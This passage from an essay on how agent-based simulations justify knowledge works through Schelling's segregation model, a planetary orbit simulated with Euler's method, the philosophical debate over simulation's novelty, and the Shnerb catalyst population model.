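# How agent-based simulations produce knowledge in the artificial sciences

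## Simulations, agents and the sciences of made things

An agent-based simulation computes what happens when many individuals, each represented separately, follow rules and affect one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), these individuals, called agents, may stand for humans, institutions or microorganisms. They may also stand for robots or the nodes of a communication network. Biologists, economists and archaeologists use such simulations to study systems that exist or once existed. Engineers also use them for systems that nobody has built yet. This second use raises a problem about knowledge, because nobody can compare a simulated robot swarm with one that doesn't exist yet. In *A Minimalist Epistemology for Agent-based Simulations in the Artificial Sciences* (2019), the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero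 argued that simulations of this second kind need their own epistemological principles, which would set out what a run justifies believing.

A model describes a system through a few chosen features and the rules that govern them. A program puts the model into a form that a computer can execute, and a run is one execution of the program from one starting state. The target system is the existing or planned system that the modeller wants to learn about. In conversation, "the simulation" can mean the model, the program or the run, but the distinction matters because each can go wrong independently. The model may misdescribe the target, the program may implement the model incorrectly, and a single run may give an unusual result by chance.

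A model is agent-based if it gives each individual its own state and rules and contains no equation for the group as a whole. The group's behaviour has to come from the individuals' interactions.

### Schelling's row of stars and zeros

One of the earliest agent-based models needed no computer, which makes its parts easy to see. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked how far people would sort themselves by colour if nobody organised the sorting and each person acted only on a preference about neighbours. In his simplest version, the agents are stars and zeros in a row. The row is their whole environment, and each agent's state consists of its type, which never changes, and its place in the row, which can.

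An agent is content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own type. An agent near an end of the row counts the four on its inner side and however many there are on its outer side. A discontented agent moves to the nearest point where the condition holds and inserts itself between two others. Distance is the number of neighbours it passes. The discontented agents take their turns from left to right. An agent that has become content by its turn stays where it is, and one that becomes discontented during the round waits until the original group has finished. Only the initial row, which is set by random digits, is random.

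A round is easy to follow on a smaller scale. Take ten agents and let the neighbourhood be two on either side instead of four:

X X O X X O O X O O

The third, fifth, sixth and eighth agents are discontented. The O in third place goes first. To its left it would find only Xs. One step to the right it would still have three Xs and a single O around it, but past the second X it has two Xs on one side and two Os on the other. That is half, so it stops there:

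X X X X O O O X O O

Next in turn is the X that began in fifth place. It now has two Xs to its left and two Os to its right, so it stays. The O that began in sixth place also stays, because two of its four neighbours are now Os. Neither has moved; the first agent's move changed their surroundings for them. That leaves the X in eighth place, with four Os around it. It travels left past three of them and joins the other Xs:

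X X X X X O O O O O

All ten agents are now content, and the types are mostly separated. Adding up each agent's neighbours gives 34, of which 12 were of the agent's own type at the start and 28 are at the end. The rule required only half of an agent's neighbours to be of its own type.

A row of ten agents chosen because it works out neatly is weak evidence, but Schelling's first row had 70 agents, 35 of each type. At the start, 26 of them were discontented. After two rounds all were content, in six clusters averaging about 12 members, and 81.5% of all neighbours were alike. Much less sorting would have been enough. Alternating clusters of five would have satisfied everyone, and strictly alternating the two types one by one would have satisfied everyone except near the ends.

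The better-known version uses a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 counters of two types scattered at random. A counter's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares, and a discontented counter moves to the nearest vacant square that satisfies it. In the starting position, roughly half of a counter's neighbours were of its own type, and about one counter in ten had no neighbour of the other type. Schelling worked through the board from the upper left corner and reached a stable arrangement in which two-thirds of the counters had no unlike neighbour. When he worked outwards from the centre from the same starting position, the share was about 40%. He concluded that the order of moves strongly affects the particular outcome but has little effect on its general character. The strength of the demand mattered much more. Sorting was slight when counters required about a third of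 their neighbours to be alike, and it rose steeply as the requirement increased from 35% to 50%.

Many later models use chance throughout the run, not only to set the starting position. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, describes a checkerboard model that the social scientist James Sakoda published one journal issue before Schelling's. An early version appears in Sakoda's 1949 dissertation. In Sakoda's model, the agents take their turns in random order. Two runs of such a model will differ, so the modeller has to run it many times to find out which results are typical. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, warn that if the runs vary more than the theory predicts, the program may contain a bug or the theory may be wrong, and that finding out which takes further analysis.

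Schelling said he knew before moving his counters that if the row settled, every agent would be in a neighbourhood at least five-ninths its own type, counting itself. He also knew that settled rows existed, and the rules seemed likely to lead to one. By moving the counters, he learned that the clusters would be more than twice the necessary size and that like neighbours would outnumber unlike ones by more than five to one.

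All of this follows from the rule and the starting row, but Herbert Simon (1996) argues in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, that a simulation can still add to our knowledge. He grants that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it. But people who hold correct premises often cannot see what those premises imply, and running a simulation can show them. He argues that simulation can also help when the modeller knows rather little about a system's inner workings, because the modeller usually wants to explain only a few properties of the whole and can leave out whatever does not affect them.

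The result may not explain segregation in real cities. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and sorting by income, without claiming that either was less powerful, and he doubted that his percentages had any counterpart in the real world. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but flatly denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. One can accept both judgements, because the model shows that a mild preference is enough to produce strong sorting under its rules, whatever happened in American cities.

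One also cannot infer the rule from the pattern. In one variant of Schelling's model, each counter needed at least three like neighbours out of eight, with no other condition, and the counters separated about as much as when the rule required half. A segregated housing pattern is therefore poor evidence of residents' motives.

### What counts as an agent

Primiero gives four properties that the literature usually ascribes to agents. Schelling's counters have some of them fully and others only in part.

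*Autonomy* means that agents process and exchange information independently and are free to interact. Each counter applies the rule to its own surroundings, and no central plan determines where it goes, though the experimenter decides whose turn it is. The counters exchange no messages and register only the type of their neighbours.

*Heterogeneity* means that agents may differ and may form groups based on shared characteristics. Schelling's model has two types of agents. All agents of the same type have the same preference, but in some versions one type is more demanding than the other.

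*Active* covers goals, reactions, bounded rationality, interaction, movement, adaptation, and some form of memory or learning. The counters have a goal of a sort, and they react and move, but they have no memory, do not learn and, as Schelling points out, never anticipate what the others will do.

*Interdependence* means that agents influence one another, directly or by changing the environment they share. This property produces the model's results. In the row of ten, two discontented agents became content without moving, because a third agent had moved.

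It seems best, then, to treat the list as a description of what agents tend to be like. If it were a strict test, one of the founding examples of the method might fail it on memory and learning. Primiero allows that the description overlaps with that of agents in game theory, but his argument depends on whether the agents exist, not on separating the two kinds.

### Things that are and things that ought to be

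The phrase "artificial sciences" comes from Simon. He describes a natural science as knowledge about the properties, behaviour and interactions of some class of things in the world. Engineers and other designers are concerned with how things ought to be to attain goals. Simon gives four marks of the artificial. Human beings put artificial things together, though not always with full forethought. These things may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking their reality in some respect. They can be characterised by functions, goals and adaptation. People often discuss them, especially when designing them, in terms of what they must do as well as what they are.

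Simon describes an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it has to work. Whether it serves its purpose depends on the fit between the two, so a designer who understands only one cannot predict success. A clock that keeps time on a mantelpiece, for example, may be useless on a pitching ship. Simon observes that in many design problems the laws governing each component are well known, but it is hard to predict what the components will do together. This difficulty makes simulation attractive and also explains the appeal of agent-based models. The designer of a robot swarm, for instance, writes the rule for each robot without knowing how a hundred of them will behave together.

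Simon's category is very wide, including farms, business firms and whole economies, most of which already exist and can be studied as they are. Primiero draws a narrower distinction, between agent-based modelling and multi-agent systems. Agent-based modelling aims at a plausible model of an existing system, often in order to explain it, and his examples are the natural and social sciences. In work on multi-agent systems, researchers define agents in simulation to create something new, and the purpose is mostly exploratory. His main examples are robotics and network theory. Here the designer is free to change the model when a run turns up something useful, whereas in agent-based modelling the target system constrains the model from the outset.

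Other authors use the two terms more loosely. Gallagher and Bryson list "multi-agent systems" as an occasional synonym for agent-based modelling, but note that it has other meanings. In engineering, it commonly means any system of interacting artificial agents, simulated or not. The two kinds of simulation also can't be told apart by their code. Suppose an engineer tried Schelling's rule as a way to make two sorts of robot separate without a central controller. The program and its runs could be identical to a sociologist's, but the sociologist's target would be a city and the engineer's would be a machine that does not exist.

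### Checking the program and checking the model

Simulation specialists divide the checking of a simulation into verification and validation. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent 2013), a standard statement of the practice, distinguishes the conceptual model (a mathematical, logical or graphical representation of the target) from the computerised model that implements it. Verification means making sure that the program implements the conceptual model correctly. Validation means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended purpose, within the conditions for which it is intended. The US Department of Defense also uses these terms officially in *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), which sets out procedures for verification, validation and a third step, accreditation.

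Schelling's board model shows why verification can be difficult. Hegselmann points out that Schelling never said what happens to a coin when two satisfactory squares are equally near, or when no square is satisfactory. Someone moving coins on a sheet of paper settles such cases without noticing, but a programmer has to write a rule for them, and that rule can't be verified against the model because the model doesn't specify one.

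Validation is always relative to a question, and a model may be valid under one set of conditions but not another. Sargent advises modellers to fix the acceptable range of accuracy before they build the model, or very early on. The most direct method of validation is to compare the model's output with data from the target. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, describe a 1974 study that did this for a computer system. Graphs of the simulated and measured behaviour disagreed, and the investigators traced the difference to the machine's use of a different job-scheduling rule from the one in its description, which the modellers had followed. Checking the program against the description could not have exposed that mistake. The modellers could discover it because the target, though artificial, already existed and its behaviour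 could be measured.

Modellers who have no observations of the target system have two options, according to Sargent and his colleagues. They can explore the model's behaviour, for instance by varying its parameters and asking experts whether the direction and rough size of the effects are reasonable, and they can compare its output with that of other models, preferably ones already validated. Sargent and his colleagues add that a high degree of confidence is then usually out of reach. If the system does not exist yet, Sargent holds that theories of how it will operate remain proposals and cannot count as validated, because there is nothing to experiment on.

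This is the ordinary situation in the fields that concern Primiero. A programmer can still verify that the code carries out the design, but the design itself may be a bad one. Simon's example is the early time-sharing systems, which let many users work on one computer. Their designers had only fragments of theory to go on. Simon reports that most predictions about performance were startlingly inaccurate, and engineers improved the systems by building them, watching how they behaved and modifying them. A main reason to simulate a design is to avoid some of that building, but this leaves open what a run can be checked against while the system it represents does not exist.

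## A planet's orbit: trusting a simulation built on equations

Primiero's contrast case is a simulation of a planet moving around the Sun. Astronomers can observe the planet, and physicists have a well-tested theory of its motion. The simulation is equation-based, which means its model uses equations to relate measurable quantities such as position, velocity and force. A computer solves these equations approximately. Researchers can check the program against the equations, and the equations against observations of the planet. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting a simulation involves more than these two kinds of checking, and the orbit is simple enough to test both views.

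### From the law of gravity to a list of positions

The modeller begins by choosing coordinates. In Primiero's version they are the distance r between the planet and the Sun and the angle θ of the line joining them. Next come formulas for the planet's kinetic energy (its energy of motion) and its potential energy (its energy of position in the Sun's gravity). Subtracting the potential from the kinetic energy gives the Lagrangian, a quantity from which a standard rule, the Euler–Lagrange equation, yields the equations of motion. If the Sun stays fixed, they are:

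r″ = r(θ′)² − GM/r²

θ″ = −2r′θ′/r

One prime marks a rate of change, and two primes mark the rate at which that rate changes. G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. The modeller also needs starting values: Earth's average distance from the Sun, no motion towards or away from it, an arbitrary angle and a fixed angular speed. The program then computes position and velocity at successive moments and displays the results as a moving planet.

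The online tutorial *Example* writes the same physics in ordinary x and y coordinates. It measures distance in astronomical units (one unit is Earth's average distance from the Sun), time in years and mass in solar masses. In these units, GM equals 4π², and the cube of an orbit's size equals the square of its period (Kepler's third law). The planet's acceleration always points towards the Sun and has strength GM/r².

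A real planet changes direction continuously, but a digital computer can only work through a finite number of steps. The programmer therefore has to discretise the equations, which means replacing continuous change with jumps of some length h. A column published by the American Mathematical Society describes Euler's method as the most elementary way to do this. In its explicit form, each step uses only the values from the step before:

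new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

With h set to one day, 365 repetitions give a list of positions for a year.

### How the equations expose the error

Each step moves the planet in a straight line, although its true path curves. On a circular orbit the velocity is at right angles to the line from the Sun, so a straight step always ends slightly outside the circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from the Sun grows by a factor of √(1 + (ωh)²), where ω is the angular speed and ωh is the angle the planet should have turned. The acceleration is at right angles to the velocity, so the speed grows by the same factor.

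Both changes add energy. The kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, rises by a fraction (ωh)². The potential energy is negative, and its magnitude shrinks by a fraction of about ½(ωh)². On a circular orbit, that magnitude is twice the kinetic energy, so the two gains are about equal. The total energy is negative and has the same magnitude as the kinetic energy, so one step raises it by about 2(ωh)² of its magnitude.

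Under the equations of motion, the orbital energy stays constant, so all of this gain is error. It can be detected by calculating the energy at the start and at the end, without knowing the planet's true position or reading through the steps.

For the Earth, ωh is about 0.0172 at one-day steps, and each step adds about 0.06%. Over a year that comes to roughly a fifth. Halving the step makes the error of each step four times smaller but doubles the number of steps, so the total halves. This first estimate treats every step as if the planet were still on its original orbit. In fact it has drifted outwards, where it moves more slowly, and the later steps add less. A second calculation can allow for the drift:

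| Length of step | Steps in a year | Energy error, first estimate | Energy error, allowing for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 22% | 15% |
| 12 hours | 730 | 11% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 1,461 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 hour | 8,766 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With one-day steps, the simulated Earth ends the year nearly a fifth farther from the Sun than it began. As the steps get finer, the output converges on one answer at the rate that the algebra predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) calls checking for this convergence probably the most important indirect technique for verifying a solution. The check is most valuable where there is no exact solution to compare with, as is usual once the modeller adds a third body such as Jupiter.

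Convergence does not show that the programmer typed in the right equations. Suppose a mistake makes the Sun's pull fall off with the cube of the distance instead of the square. At the Earth's distance of one unit, the pull is the same under both laws because 1² = 1³, so with fine enough steps the faulty program will still produce the correct circular orbit. A test at four units would reveal the mistake. By Kepler's law, a planet there should return after eight years, since 4³ = 8². In the faulty program, the Sun would pull on it with only a quarter of the correct force, and a planet starting at the right speed for its orbit would never come back. This is why the encyclopedia distinguishes verifying the code, which means checking that it carries out the intended algorithm, from verifying the solution, which means checking that it is close to the solution of the original equations.

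Convergence also does not show whether the equations describe the solar system accurately. These equations leave out the other planets, so finer steps bring the output closer to the orbit Earth would have if it were the Sun's only planet. Only observations of the real Earth can show how much the omission matters.

### Is the orbit program a simulation?

Whether computing a planet's orbit counts as simulation depends on the definition. In 1990 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined computer simulation as any computer-implemented method for exploring mathematical models "where analytic methods are not available", meaning that nobody can solve the equations exactly. The simplest orbit, one planet around a fixed Sun, does not qualify under this definition because mathematicians can solve its equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists also use simulations when exact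 solutions exist.

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, returns to a broader definition from his 2004 book. A physical computing device provides a "core simulation" of an object or process if it produces, over time, solutions to a computational model that correctly represents that object or process. If the model also correctly represents the structure of a real system, the device simulates that system with respect to the behaviour in question. The orbit program meets this definition, but only while it is running. Humphreys does not count a file of code as a simulation. A full simulation also arranges the solutions in the right order, for example as a moving picture or a table of dates and positions.

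The word "correctly" in the definition is a problem because it means that the program with the wrong law of gravity would not count as a simulation of the solar system at all, even a bad one. The encyclopedia reports that Ramón Alvarado, who regards simulations as scientific instruments, prefers a definition that allows for failure, since a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. A designed robot swarm raises a different problem, because there is no real system yet for the model to represent correctly. This is partly why Primiero's minimal account replaces the definition.

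### Four claims and four denials

In *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009), Frigg and Reiss collected four claims about the novelty of simulation and rejected them all as reasons for a new philosophy of science. They argued that the philosophical problems simulation raises are mostly old ones that also arise with models and experiments, though they did not deny that simulation is new and important as science.

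The metaphysical claim is that simulations create parallel worlds in which scientists can experiment under better conditions than in the real one. Frigg and Reiss accept that a scientist running a simulation studies a stand-in for the target, but so does one who tests a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel or gives a drug to mice. A simulated Earth is no more a parallel world than an Earth worked out on paper. Humphreys agrees with them on this point.

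The methodological claim is that simulation lies in between theorising and experimenting. Frigg and Reiss ask what "in between" could mean. If it means more reliable than theory and less reliable than experiment, the claim is false. The walls of a wind tunnel disturb the air, so a carefully calibrated simulation can sometimes be more reliable than the experiment. If it means that simulation mixes features of both, or mediates between them, the same is true of many models worked out on paper. Humphreys also thinks the phrase is best taken as a metaphor, but he still considers computational science a new kind of activity.

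The remaining claims are that simulation requires a new theory of knowledge (the epistemic claim) and a new account of how models relate to the world (the semantic claim).

Frigg and Reiss answer the epistemic claim by dividing the problem in two. One part is the mathematical question of whether the computer's solution is close enough to the true solution, and the other is whether the model represents its target, which scientists have to ask of every model, computerised or not. The errors in the orbit simulation divide neatly in this way. The outward drift is a fault in the calculation, the missing Jupiter is a fault in the model, and a modeller can correct either without touching the other.

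They answer the semantic claim with the example of a pendulum that has a hinge in its arm. Physicists can solve the equation exactly if the hinge is locked, but they need a computer if it swings freely. The symbol for the angle means the same thing in both cases. Likewise, adding Jupiter to the model of the Earth's orbit makes the mathematics much harder, but x and y still give the Earth's position.

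Humphreys replies that applying a model to the world takes more than saying what its symbols stand for. How the equations are written often decides whether anyone can solve them. The orbit supports this point. The energy error calculated above arises when the equations use x and y coordinates. If they use distance and angle instead, Euler's method makes no error on a perfectly circular orbit, apart from rounding, because neither the distance nor the angular speed changes. The theory, the planet and the numerical method are the same in both versions, but the x and y version is 15% out after a year.

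Frigg and Reiss could call this a mathematical matter too. Humphreys responds that mathematical results can have philosophical consequences, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems did. He also concedes that the disagreement depends on what counts as philosophical and as new, and that he has no strict test for either. Imbert (2019) suggests judging by consequences instead, by looking at how scientists' practices at the computational, mathematical, representational and social stages of the work affect the validity of the beliefs they form.

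### Opacity, time and practice

Humphreys mainly argues that computers have pushed human beings away from the centre of science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters to justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of this impossible. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us. Primiero adds that opacity varies with access, so the designer, programmer and user of a simulation may know very different amounts about it.

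A patient person could work through the 365 one-day steps in a year with pencil and paper, so at that step size the simulation isn't essentially opaque. Reducing the first-estimate error to one part in a million would take about 79 million steps a year, which nobody could check one by one. The energy test would still be as easy as before, though. Opacity matters less when a theory identifies a quantity that must stay constant, because the user can then test the whole calculation without following every step.

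Some philosophers think that users don't need inside knowledge even where no such test exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people may trust a simulation if it comes from a process that mostly yields true results. Their evidence for reliability includes the methods and the competence of the experts behind it. John Symons and Jack Horner had already argued that software is hard to judge by its record, because conventional statistics may not describe how errors are distributed in a program, and testing every path through a typical scientific program would take far too long. The program with the wrong law of gravity, for example, could have a perfect record on planets one unit from the Sun and still fail completely on the first one farther out.

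A simulation takes time to compute, and its output represents the passage of time in the target. Frigg and Reiss argue that only the dates attached to the results matter to what they represent, and that nothing would be lost if a computer could produce all the results instantly. This seems right for the orbit, since the 200th step represents the 200th day however long the computer takes to calculate it. Humphreys agrees that the two times need not match, but he points out that a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run could not forecast the weather.

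This leads to his last point, that philosophers of science should ask what people can do in practice as well as what is possible in principle. He calls the instantaneous computer a philosophical fantasy. With Euler's method, making the error ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps, and each step adds a little rounding error because the computer stores a limited number of digits. A better numerical method would reach the same accuracy with far less computation. For a single planet the computing time hardly matters, but in a large simulation it can determine which equations the modeller uses.

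Kevin Korb and Steven Mascaro took a middle position in 2009. As Primiero reports, they accept that simulation brings new problems and techniques, such as debugging, but expect the epistemology of experiments to be rich enough to deal with them. They point out that experimenters also approximate, measure continuous processes with finite precision, and calibrate their equipment against earlier measurements. The comparison fits the orbit quite well, since choosing a step length is rather like choosing how finely to measure. But an instrument reading depends partly on the planet, while shortening the step improves the calculation without adding information about the planet, so the analogy doesn't make a run a substitute for observation.

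### When the two questions run together

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that simulation results "are not automatically reliable", even when they start from good theory, and that deciding which ones to trust takes much effort and expertise. He describes the reasoning involved as downward, because it runs from theory to particular cases; motley, because it also draws on approximations, programming tricks and fictions; and autonomous, because data are often too scarce to check the results directly. Simulating a planet's orbit also involves reasoning from theory to a particular case, but it hardly relies on the motley additions, and its results can be checked against centuries of observations. This makes it an easy case, while Winsberg was mainly concerned with harder ones.

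Frigg and Reiss reply that all three features also occur in models that need no computer. They add that the features do not justify a result, citing a family of economic models that have all three but that economists do not generally regard as trustworthy. They agree, though, that a good theory of knowledge would have to explain how results obtained in this way can be justified, and that philosophers do not yet have such a theory.

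Winsberg's stronger objection is that, in practice, modellers often can't check the solution and the model separately, so they test both together by comparing the simulation's output with known facts. This comparison can miss errors. For example, a modeller might see the simulated Earth drifting outwards and not realise that Euler's method is the cause. The modeller might then add a slight drag, attribute it to dust in space and adjust its strength until the Earth stays in place. The output would then agree with observation, but only because a false assumption cancels a numerical error.

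Halving the step reveals the mistake. Euler's method then adds energy at half the rate, the drag removes it at the old rate, and the Earth spirals inwards. This supports Frigg and Reiss, who insist that the two questions are distinct and worth asking separately because errors can cancel. But a modeller whose simulation already takes up a whole supercomputer may lack the computing power for finer steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some modellers deliberately choose equations that cancel discretisation errors, which makes it unclear what it would mean to check the equations on their own.

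Frigg and Reiss concede much of this. If a model with an exact solution disagrees with the data, its assumptions must be wrong, barring a mistake in the algebra, but if a simulation disagrees, the assumptions, the algorithm or both may be wrong. They recognise this as a version of the Duhem problem, an old difficulty in which scientists can test several assumptions only together. They grant that the problem is new to modelling and that the strategies for dealing with it in simulation probably differ from those used elsewhere. The two sides disagree less than they appear to from their slogans. Frigg and Reiss's division fits the orbit because its equations are simple, solvable and well tested, and Winsberg's objection is stronger for simulations that have fewer of these advantages.

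### A philosophy built on equations

Nearly all of this debate concerns equation-based simulations. In 2021 David Anzola, writing about agent-based simulation in the social sciences, complained that research on equation-based simulation in physics and climate science had disproportionately shaped the philosophy of simulation. He said this was because the method had historically been more common in those fields, and added that social scientists who build agent-based models had developed their own philosophy largely in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports and endorses a similar criticism Wendy Parker made of Winsberg's three features, that reasoning "downward" from theory poorly describes what modellers do when they have no established quantitative theory to start from.

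Humphreys calls the brief treatment of agent-based simulations in his 2004 book a major deficiency, because they are in some ways very different from equation-based ones. Often a large-scale pattern appears only when someone runs the model, and describing it takes concepts that the rules for the individual agents do not contain. People usually cannot inspect the steps between the rules and the pattern.

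Schelling's board has no orbital energy that must stay constant. It also has no step length to halve, because a counter's move doesn't approximate some smoother motion. In the orbit program, updating the velocity first and using the new value to move the planet keeps the energy error small instead of letting it build up, and the equations show that this order of calculation is better. Schelling's two orders of moving the counters also gave different results, but neither result was an error, because there was no equation for either to approximate.

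## A population that dies out in the equations and survives as agents

Schelling started from rules for individuals and had no equation to compare them with. For many other populations, modellers can write both the rules and an equation. *The importance of being discrete* (Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues, 2000) describes a population that dies out according to the equation but multiplies when a computer simulates the individuals one by one.

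The model has two kinds of agent, A and B, which move at random over a grid. The A agents are catalysts, which never die or reproduce. Each B agent dies at rate μ and splits into two at rate λ for every catalyst on its site. (A death rate of 0.8 means that the chance of dying within a very short time is 0.8 times the length of that time.) A B agent that shares its site with three catalysts reproduces at rate 3λ, and one with no catalyst on its site can't reproduce. A site can hold any number of B agents.

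A mean-field equation replaces individual encounters with their average over the population. Epidemiologists use such equations, as do some designers of robot swarms. Here, the equation treats every B agent as if it always had the average number of catalysts beside it. If that number is a, and b is the average number of B agents per site, then

rate of change of b = (λa − μ)b

The full equation has another term for the wandering of the B agents, but it vanishes if they start out evenly spread. Then b changes by a factor of e^((λa − μ)t) in time t. If λa is less than μ, deaths outnumber births and the population shrinks towards zero.

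In the simulation, the average number of B agents grew exponentially under conditions where the equation gives an exponential decline. The B agents were concentrated in islands around the catalysts. Shnerb and colleagues also put a single catalyst on an otherwise empty grid, which makes λa almost zero, and the colony around it still grew. While the catalyst stayed where it was, the B agents on its site multiplied. When it hopped to a neighbouring site, it had fewer B agents around it, and the colony had to build up again. If D_A and D_B are the rates at which the two kinds of agent hop to any one neighbouring site, and the grid has d dimensions, the colony's growth rate is roughly

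λ − μ − 2dD_B − 2dD_A ln(λ/D_B)

The third term is the loss of B agents that wander off, and the last is the setback caused by the catalyst's own hops. The formula does not include the average density of catalysts.

### Why the average misleads

A simpler case has an exact solution. Suppose that neither kind of agent moves and the catalysts are scattered independently, with an average of one per site, so the number on each site follows a Poisson distribution. Let λ be 0.5 and μ be 0.8. Under the mean-field equation, the population then shrinks as e^(−0.3t), to 0.30 of its starting size at time 4.

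On a site with k catalysts, however, the expected number of B agents changes by a factor of e^((0.5k − 0.8)t). Averaging this over the sites gives

e^(−0.8t) × e^(e^(0.5t) − 1)

At time 4 this is about 24 times the starting population, or 80 times the mean-field value. The table shows where the B agents are by then.

| Catalysts on the site | Share of sites | Change in B by time 4 | Contribution to the average |
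|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | × 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 36.8% | × 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 18.4% | × 2.2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 6.1% | × 16 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.5% | × 122 | 1.86 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | × 898 or more | 20.86 |

The population is shrinking on nearly three-quarters of the sites, but fewer than four sites in a thousand contain 86% of the B agents. Because growth is exponential, a population gains more from an extra catalyst than it loses from a missing one. If one site has two catalysts and another has none, their populations change by factors of 2.2 and 0.04 by time 4, an average of 1.13. If each site had one catalyst instead, both populations would fall to 0.30 of their starting size.

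The mean-field equation is correct at the very start, when the average B agent has one catalyst beside it. But B agents multiply where there are many catalysts and die out where there are few, so the average B agent soon has more catalysts beside it. By time 4 it shares its site with 7.4. The total number of B agents falls to 0.86 of its starting value just before time 1 and then rises. This result depends on the catalysts coming in whole numbers and being unevenly spread. Treating the B agents as a continuous quantity would not change any of these averages.

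The figure of 24 depends on very rare sites, so a small grid will usually fall short of it. With 100 sites, there is about a 70% chance that none has five or more catalysts, and the expected growth is then only 3.4-fold. The figure of 24 also depends on unlimited room. If growth stopped once a site had 100 times its starting population, the overall increase would again be about 3.4-fold. The population would still grow, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to any real population, which would run out of space or food.

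### Does life always win?

The subtitle of the paper by Shnerb and colleagues is "life always wins on the surface". They based this claim on a renormalisation group analysis, a technique from physics that repeatedly averages out the smallest fluctuations and works out the rates at which the system effectively behaves on larger scales. If l measures the scale and D is D_A + D_B, the effective reproduction rate changes as

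dλ/dl = λ(2 − d + λ/2πD)

On a line or a surface, where d is 1 or 2, the bracket is always positive. The effective λ therefore keeps growing with scale until births outweigh deaths, however low it starts. In three dimensions, the bracket is negative if λ is below 2πD, and whether the population survives depends on the rates. The result for surfaces holds only if the surface is large enough. When Shnerb and colleagues repeated one of their two-dimensional simulations on a system a quarter of the size, the population went extinct.

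In *Branching Random Walk with Catalysts*, Kesten and Sidoravicius (2003) found the claim hard to interpret for the discrete model, because the analysis behind it relied on a kind of continuum limit. They proved that in one and two dimensions, the mean number of B agents per site does tend to infinity, faster than exponentially, whatever the rates. But they also proved that in any number of dimensions, a high enough death rate makes the B agents at any given site eventually disappear for good.

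Both can be true because the mean covers every possible history of the catalysts, including extremely rare ones. Suppose the B agents stay still and only the catalysts wander. In almost every history, each site receives the average number of catalysts over a long time, so the expected number of B agents there changes at the long-run rate λa − μ, as in the mean-field equation. Kesten and Sidoravicius showed that the B agents die out if μ is more than twice λa. In a few histories, though, catalysts pile up on the site and linger. *Intermittency on catalysts* (Gärtner, den Hollander and Maillard, 2007) describes how such sparse, high peaks dominate the mean. In one or two dimensions, they make it grow without limit, even though the site almost certainly ends up empty.

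Shnerb and colleagues were right that life wins on surfaces if winning means growth in the mean, but they were wrong for high death rates if it means that B agents can still be found at a given place. The example with fixed catalysts favours life more than the full model does, because a site with many catalysts keeps them forever. Shnerb and colleagues excluded that case from their analysis.

Simulation alone probably could not have settled this. Researchers usually deal with chance variation by running the program many times and averaging the results, but a thousand runs may not include any of the histories that determine the mean. The simulation was enough to show that the mean-field equation can fail badly, but the general claim needed a proof, which led to a change in the claim.

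Shnerb and colleagues also suggested that most species in nature might survive this way despite a negative average growth rate, and that the model might explain why most ecosystems are two-dimensional. They compared the simulation with the mean-field equation, not with data on any species, so both suggestions remain conjectures.

### Agents against equations, or individuals against averages?

Some equations get right what the mean-field equation gets wrong. The formula that gave 24 is one, and Gärtner and colleagues study another for the full model, the parabolic Anderson equation. It has the same form as the mean-field equation, with one term for wandering and one for growth, but it uses the actual number of catalysts at each site and moment instead of the overall average. Its solution is the exact average number of B agents at each site, given how the catalysts moved. The mean-field equation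 fails because it averages over the catalysts before solving for the number of B agents.

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, the economist and modeller Joshua Epstein (2005) argues more generally against treating agents and equations as opposites. He points out that every agent-based model is a computer program, and every program has an equivalent partial recursive function. These functions start from a few trivial operations, such as adding one to a number, and combine them in a few permitted ways. The most distinctive of these ways is recursion, which computes each value from the one before, much as a simulation computes each state of its agents from the previous state. In principle, then, one could write any agent-based model as a set of explicit formulas.

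Epstein infers that every run is a strict deduction and that every state it reaches is literally a theorem. This includes runs with random draws, because a computer normally produces those draws by a fixed rule. A common rule multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Anyone who restarts the program from the same first number, called the seed, will get the same run.

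This seems right, and it answers the complaint that agent-based models are not mathematical. Epstein concedes that the formulas might be extremely complex and hard to interpret, and says the real issue is whether the equations or the program are more illuminating. But the equivalent recursive functions can't expose a coding error, because they are only the program in another notation. If a programmer coding the Shnerb model mistakenly lets B agents reproduce when a catalyst is on a neighbouring site, the functions will contain the same mistake, and every run will still be a strict deduction, though from the wrong premises. In the orbit simulation, by contrast, the physicist had the law of gravity before anyone wrote the program, and could derive from it that energy stays constant and how fast the error should shrink with finer steps.

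A formula derived independently of the program is much more useful. For the Shnerb model, a programmer could switch off movement and check that the population at sites with k catalysts grows on average by a factor of e^((λk − μ)t). A program with the mistake above would fail this test. Breitwieser (2025), in a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, describes software that can handle 500 billion agents and tests it on example models against experimental data or an analytical solution. Testing a special case covers only the code that the case uses, so the test without movement would not catch an error in how the agents move.

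### Every state of the system

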